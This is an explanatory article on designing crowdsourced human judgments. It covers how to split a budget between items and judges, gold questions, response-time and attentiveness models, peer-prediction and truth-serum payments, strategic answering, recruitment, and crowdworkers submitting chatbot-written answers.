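*Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008) provides the best-known early evidence that a few non-experts can replace an expert. The researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to do five language tasks, giving them short instructions and collecting ten answers per item. In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 headlines expressed six emotions. The researchers averaged several workers' ratings and checked how closely the average followed experts' ratings.

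On average, four workers matched one expert. Two were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while joy required seven and surprise required nine. Even ten workers were not enough for fear. The standard was fairly low for some emotions, since one expert's ratings of anger had a correlation of only 0.46 with the other experts' ratings.

Those figures don't show whether a project should buy four answers for each item or one answer for four times as many items. Suppose the aim is to estimate a chatbot's average score over many questions. With $B$ answers to spend and $K$ on each question, the variance of the estimate is

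$$\frac{K\sigma_q^2+\sigma_j^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_q^2$ is how much the true scores vary between questions and $\sigma_j^2$ is how much judges vary on the same question. Raising $K$ only makes this larger, so one answer per question is best.

Experiments with related aims mostly support spreading answers over more items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that when people rate documents to rank competing systems, one rating on each document gave more stable rankings than two ratings on half as many documents. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used some of a panel's answers to predict the rest. In its three datasets, a second additional answer on an item reduced prediction error less than 40% as much as the first did. Spreading a fixed budget over more items did better in all 15 comparisons, and significantly better in 14.

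The advice can reverse when the project needs to measure each item accurately. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compared ways of testing whether one system is better than another. More items help more than extra judges if the test only counts which system wins each item, but up to 100 judges per item may be worthwhile if it uses the size of the scores. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of judges per item rises when the analysis accounts for each judge's habits across items, from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another.

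A project that collects only one answer per item can't estimate reliability from agreement, because no two judges label the same item. It needs gold questions or some overlap between judges.

The number of answers can vary by item. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes a rule that keeps buying answers until the pooled label is confident enough, with a cap so that a few difficult items can't use up the budget. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time, err independently, and the target is 95% confidence. A lead of two votes gives 94% confidence, so the rule stops at a lead of three. Without a cap, the rule takes 4.8 answers per item on average and gets 98.5% of the labels right. A majority vote gets 94% right with five answers per item and would need 11 to do as well as the rule.

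A project can also spend its money on better judges. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) trained language models on good labels at $1 each and weak labels at 10 cents each. Buying only weak labels worked best with $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above $1,024. The prices were arbitrary, so a real project would have different thresholds.

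### Catching careless judges

Gold questions are the most direct check, but judges have to answer many of them. If a project keeps only judges who get at least eight of ten gold questions right, it will keep 93% of judges who are right nine times in ten and about 5% of guessers. The ten gold questions use a fifth of the budget if each judge answers 50 questions, and all of it if each judge answers ten.

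Gold questions can also be used to weight workers' answers. Snow and colleagues used them to estimate each worker's confusion matrix, then summed the resulting log-odds weights for each item. Compared with majority vote, this raised accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on textual entailment (whether one sentence follows from another) and 3.4 points on the order of events. But each test used the known answers to 95% of the items to predict the other 5%. A project with that many known answers would have little need for a crowd, and one with fewer would probably gain less from the weighting.

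Far fewer known objects may be enough if each judge answers questions about all of them. Saldias-Fuentes and colleagues used about 40 to calibrate their judges. In an earlier test that used computer classifiers instead of people, accuracy rose from 20% to about 70% with the first ten known objects and then levelled off.

The answer key can be wrong too. In another of Snow and colleagues' tasks, workers chose which meaning of "president" applied in a sentence. The majority disagreed with the experts' key on only one sentence, by nine votes to one, and the majority was right. The key had classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company. A project that rejected workers for missing that question would have lost the nine who answered correctly.

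Rejecting judges after paying them is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had to discard the work of 23 out of 41 crowdworkers, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. The crowd therefore ended up costing more than local students, who had cost $68.75 per 100 examples.

**Response times** need no extra data collection, because crowdsourcing platforms already record them. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2016), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied workers who judged whether a web page was about a name in a news article. Very fast and very slow answers tended to be worse, but the pattern varied between items. Among the 13 items with enough answers to check, slower answers were clearly better on three and clearly worse on two. Workers could answer an easy question about Switzerland very quickly, but they needed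 time to read before judging an ambiguous street name.

The BCCTime model learns a time window for each item and a *propensity* for each worker, which is the chance that the worker makes a genuine attempt. A genuine answer falls inside the window and follows the worker's confusion matrix. Any other answer comes from a distribution that doesn't depend on the truth, so it doesn't affect the inferred label.

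They scored each method by AUC, on which a random ranking of the items gets 0.5:

| Method | US workers | Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| One accuracy per worker | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Kim and Ghahramani's model | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| The same, with propensity but no times | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| BCCTime | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Venanzi and colleagues report gains of 8% and 11% over the best earlier method. For the US workers, nearly all of the gain came from adding propensity, and the times contributed less than one point. The times mattered much more for the Indian workers. On a third dataset, of tweets about the weather, BCCTime did about as well as majority vote, and it had no clear advantage when there were few answers.

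The score of 0.21 in the first row of the table would mean that pages with more votes for "relevant" were usually less relevant. Reversing the ranking by vote share gives scores of 0.79 and 0.69, which match BCCTime's. A reversed label somewhere in the scoring could explain this, and if so, BCCTime may have had no real advantage over counting votes.

**Ordinary users of a chatbot** are harder to check. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. The company can't insert gold questions, because users choose what to ask. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose drawing the two answers from two models of unequal quality. If careful people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, user $j$ picks it with probability

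$$\tfrac12+\eta_j\left(\mu-\tfrac12\right)$$

where $\eta_j$ is the user's *attentiveness*, from 0 for guessing to 1 for full care. If $\mu$ is 0.9, a user who picks the stronger model 70% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5.

The choices alone don't identify both a user's attentiveness and $\mu$. A fully attentive user with $\mu=0.6$ behaves just like a user with attentiveness 0.2 and $\mu=1$. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen examples to measure $\mu$, and they mostly assume that it is the same for every user. Under that assumption, a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, much as a fruit lover looks unreliable under a model that assumes a single truth.

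A test of the method used 400 simulated users, each making 50 comparisons. Dropping the least attentive fifth of users before training raised the trained model's win rate against the original model by one to six percentage points in four tests. It made no difference when the two models being compared were equally good. Measuring each user's attentiveness well requires a fairly wide gap in quality between the two models. If $\mu$ is 0.74 and a user's attentiveness is 0.5, an estimate of that attentiveness from 50 choices has a standard error of about 0.29.

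### Paying for honest answers

Gold questions don't exist for matters of taste. *Peer prediction* avoids them by making a judge's pay depend on another judge's answer.

Paying judges a bonus for agreeing with each other can reward lying. Suppose it is 90% likely that tiramisu needs eggs, and each judge independently remembers the right answer 80% of the time. A judge who remembers "no" should still expect another honest judge to say "yes" 62% of the time, so "yes" is more likely to earn the bonus.

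Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a better payment in 2005. The program uses the first judge's answer to predict the second judge's, and pays the first judge for the accuracy of that prediction. After "yes", it predicts another "yes" with probability 0.78, and after "no", with probability 0.62. If the payment is £1 minus the squared error, it works out like this:

| First judge | Second judge says "yes" | Second judge says "no" |
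|---|---|---|
| Says "yes" | 95p | 39p |
| Says "no" | 85p | 62p |

A judge who remembers "no" now expects 76.3p for saying so and 73.5p for saying "yes". Honesty pays, though by less than 3p.

The program needs the right prior and response model to make these predictions. Also, honesty is the best choice only if the other judge is honest. If everybody always says "yes", each judge gets 95p, while honest judges average 81p.

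Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, from 2004, doesn't require the program to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be, as in the surprisingly popular method that Prelec later helped to develop. In its simplest form, a person who gives answer $k$ scores

$$\log\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\sum_j \bar x_j\log\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}$$

where $\bar x_j$ is the actual share of answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric average of everyone's predictions for it, and $y_j$ is this person's own prediction. The first part rewards surprisingly popular answers. The second part is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

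Suppose 40% of the café's customers say they prefer fruit desserts, and the average predictions are 25% for fruit and 75% for coffee. A customer who says "fruit" and predicts 30% for fruit scores $\log(0.40/0.25)=0.47$ for the answer and −0.02 for the prediction, a total of 0.45. If the café pays £1 plus the score in pounds, this customer gets £1.45. A customer who made the same prediction but answered "coffee" would get about 75p.

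Customers don't know these shares when they answer, but those who like fruit will tend to take their own taste as a sign that others like it too, so they expect fruit to be more common than the crowd predicts. Prelec proved that in a large crowd whose members start from the same prior and update it by Bayes' rule, answering honestly gives the highest expected score as long as everyone else is honest. But a customer who knows that fruit is less popular than people think would do better to say "coffee".

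Tests with real people have had mixed results:

- In a 2011 experiment with online workers, Shaw, Horton and Chen found that people did more accurate work when they had to think about their peers' answers and their pay depended on it. Most other incentives had weak effects.
- John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed about 2,000 psychologists in 2012 and told one group that more truthful answers, as measured by the truth serum, would mean larger donations to charity. In this group, 22.5% admitted having stopped collecting data early because they had the result they wanted, compared with 15.6% of the others. The psychologists didn't see the formula, so the claim that it could detect lies may have had as much effect as the payments.
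- Gao, Mao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game with peer-prediction payments in 2014. The players learned to coordinate on uninformative answers. Without those payments, most players were honest.

A flat fee may therefore work better than either scheme when an honest answer takes no more effort than a dishonest one. Payments that depend on other people's answers make more sense when the judges can't coordinate and have a reason to hide the truth.

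### Judges who answer to steer the result

Some judges care how their answers are used. A gelatine seller could answer honestly about eggs and coffee, earn the cook's trust, and then say that tiramisu needs gelatine. A model that assigns each judge a single reliability would miss this, because the seller lies about only one ingredient.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers can give a judge a reason to lie, even one with no stake in what the program learns. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows this with an example, adapted here to the café. A waiter thinks it 70% likely that tiramisu will outsell cheesecake tomorrow. The program first lets the waiter bet on either dessert, with a prize of £1 for a correct bet. It then offers a second bet to measure how strong the waiter's opinion is, with a prize of 75p on the dessert the waiter picked or £1.50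 on the other. The café pays out on one of the two bets, chosen at random. The waiter can expect to win more by betting on cheesecake first, because the second bet then offers £1.50 on tiramisu.

| First bet | Best second bet | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Tiramisu (honest) | Tiramisu, for 75p | 61p |
| Cheesecake (dishonest) | Tiramisu, for £1.50 | 67.5p |

The waiter earns more by lying in the first round, and the program wrongly concludes that cheesecake has a 50% to 67% chance of selling more.

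A method of questioning is *incentive compatible* if people can't gain by lying. The simplest such method asks a fixed list of questions and pays out on one at random, so no answer can affect a later question. But the café would need a list of about 100 questions to find, to the nearest penny, what sure payment a waiter values as much as a coin toss for £1. A program that halves the range after each answer needs only seven. Echenique and Prasad prove that this faster search can be incentive compatible if the payment depends only on the final decision.

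Sometimes the program can correct for the lies instead. If it raises the sure payment until the waiter accepts, the waiter will hold out for too much. Under mild assumptions, each true value leads to a different accepted payment, so the program can infer the true value from the payment.

In more complex settings, giving people an incentive to answer honestly can require many questions. For general preferences, the number of questions needed by the method Echenique and Prasad analyse may grow exponentially with the number of things to learn. For beliefs about $n$ possible outcomes, they found a method where it grows roughly as $n^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This method guarantees that with high probability nobody can gain more than a small amount by lying, and it needs only slightly more questions than fast methods that ignore incentives.

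### Recruiting the judges

The web-page task shows why recruitment and pay matter. Workers in the US and India judged the same pages for one cent per answer. The US workers were right 77% of the time and the Indian workers 68%. But about 78% of the pages were irrelevant, so someone who answered "irrelevant" every time would have done at least as well as either group. Venanzi and colleagues mention a guideline of at least ten cents a minute for ethical studies. At one cent per answer, a worker would have to judge each page in six seconds to earn that much.

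A large number of answers can come from a small crowd. Only 25 people supplied the 11,205 answers from India. Snow and colleagues also found that a few workers did much of the work, and they point out that one person could break the rules by using several accounts.

For questions of taste, the judges also need to resemble the people whose tastes matter. If a group makes up 10% of the café's customers, a random sample of ten will miss it 35% of the time. The café would need to sample 29 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one member. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests that cost is probably why few datasets have judges who reflect the whole target population on every item. It recommends first analysing existing data to see which kinds of items divide which kinds of people, then spending the budget on those.

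### Answers written by machines

Judges can now paste a question into a chatbot and submit its reply. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from a crowd, 44 had seen machine-written ones, and the share rose to 60% among those with more than five years' experience. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

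These figures are for researchers who noticed the problem, and they don't measure the share of answers that language models wrote. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two other studies on how many participants use language models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers used them to produce text. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that 34% of participants on the platform Prolific said they used them for open-ended questions.

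The most common warning signs of AI-generated answers were a machine-like style and unusual speed, each mentioned by 64% of the researchers who had seen such answers. Only 11% had used detection software, which is unreliable. Most had expected the problem and taken precautions, usually warnings or attention checks. About a third of those who took precautions had disabled copying and pasting. None of these measures stops a determined worker, and a pasted "yes" or "no" is too short to have a recognisable style.

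Reliability models can make matters worse. Suppose 34 of 100 judges paste from the same chatbot, and it gives a wrong answer. The majority will then usually be wrong unless the other 66 are right more than about 76% of the time. Most of the methods described so far would miss the problem:

| Method | How it would treat pasted answers |
|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene, ZenCrowd, GLAD | As accurate, because they agree with each other |
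| Crowd-BT, rationality models | As reliable, for the same reason |
| Gold questions | As correct, if the chatbot knows the answers |
| Cai and Li's attentiveness | As attentive, if the chatbot prefers the stronger model |
| BCCTime | As doubtful only if they arrive too quickly or too slowly |

None of the artificial spammers in the earlier tests pasted from a shared source, so a method's success against them is little evidence that it can handle judges who do. Models of shared errors are more likely to detect the copying, but they can't identify which group is right from the answers alone.

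The harm from pasted chatbot answers depends on the question. A chatbot may well be right about whether tiramisu needs eggs, so the main danger there is counting the same answer 34 times. But a pasted answer is no evidence of what the café's customers like, however sensible it looks. The café can avoid most pasted answers by asking people at their tables.
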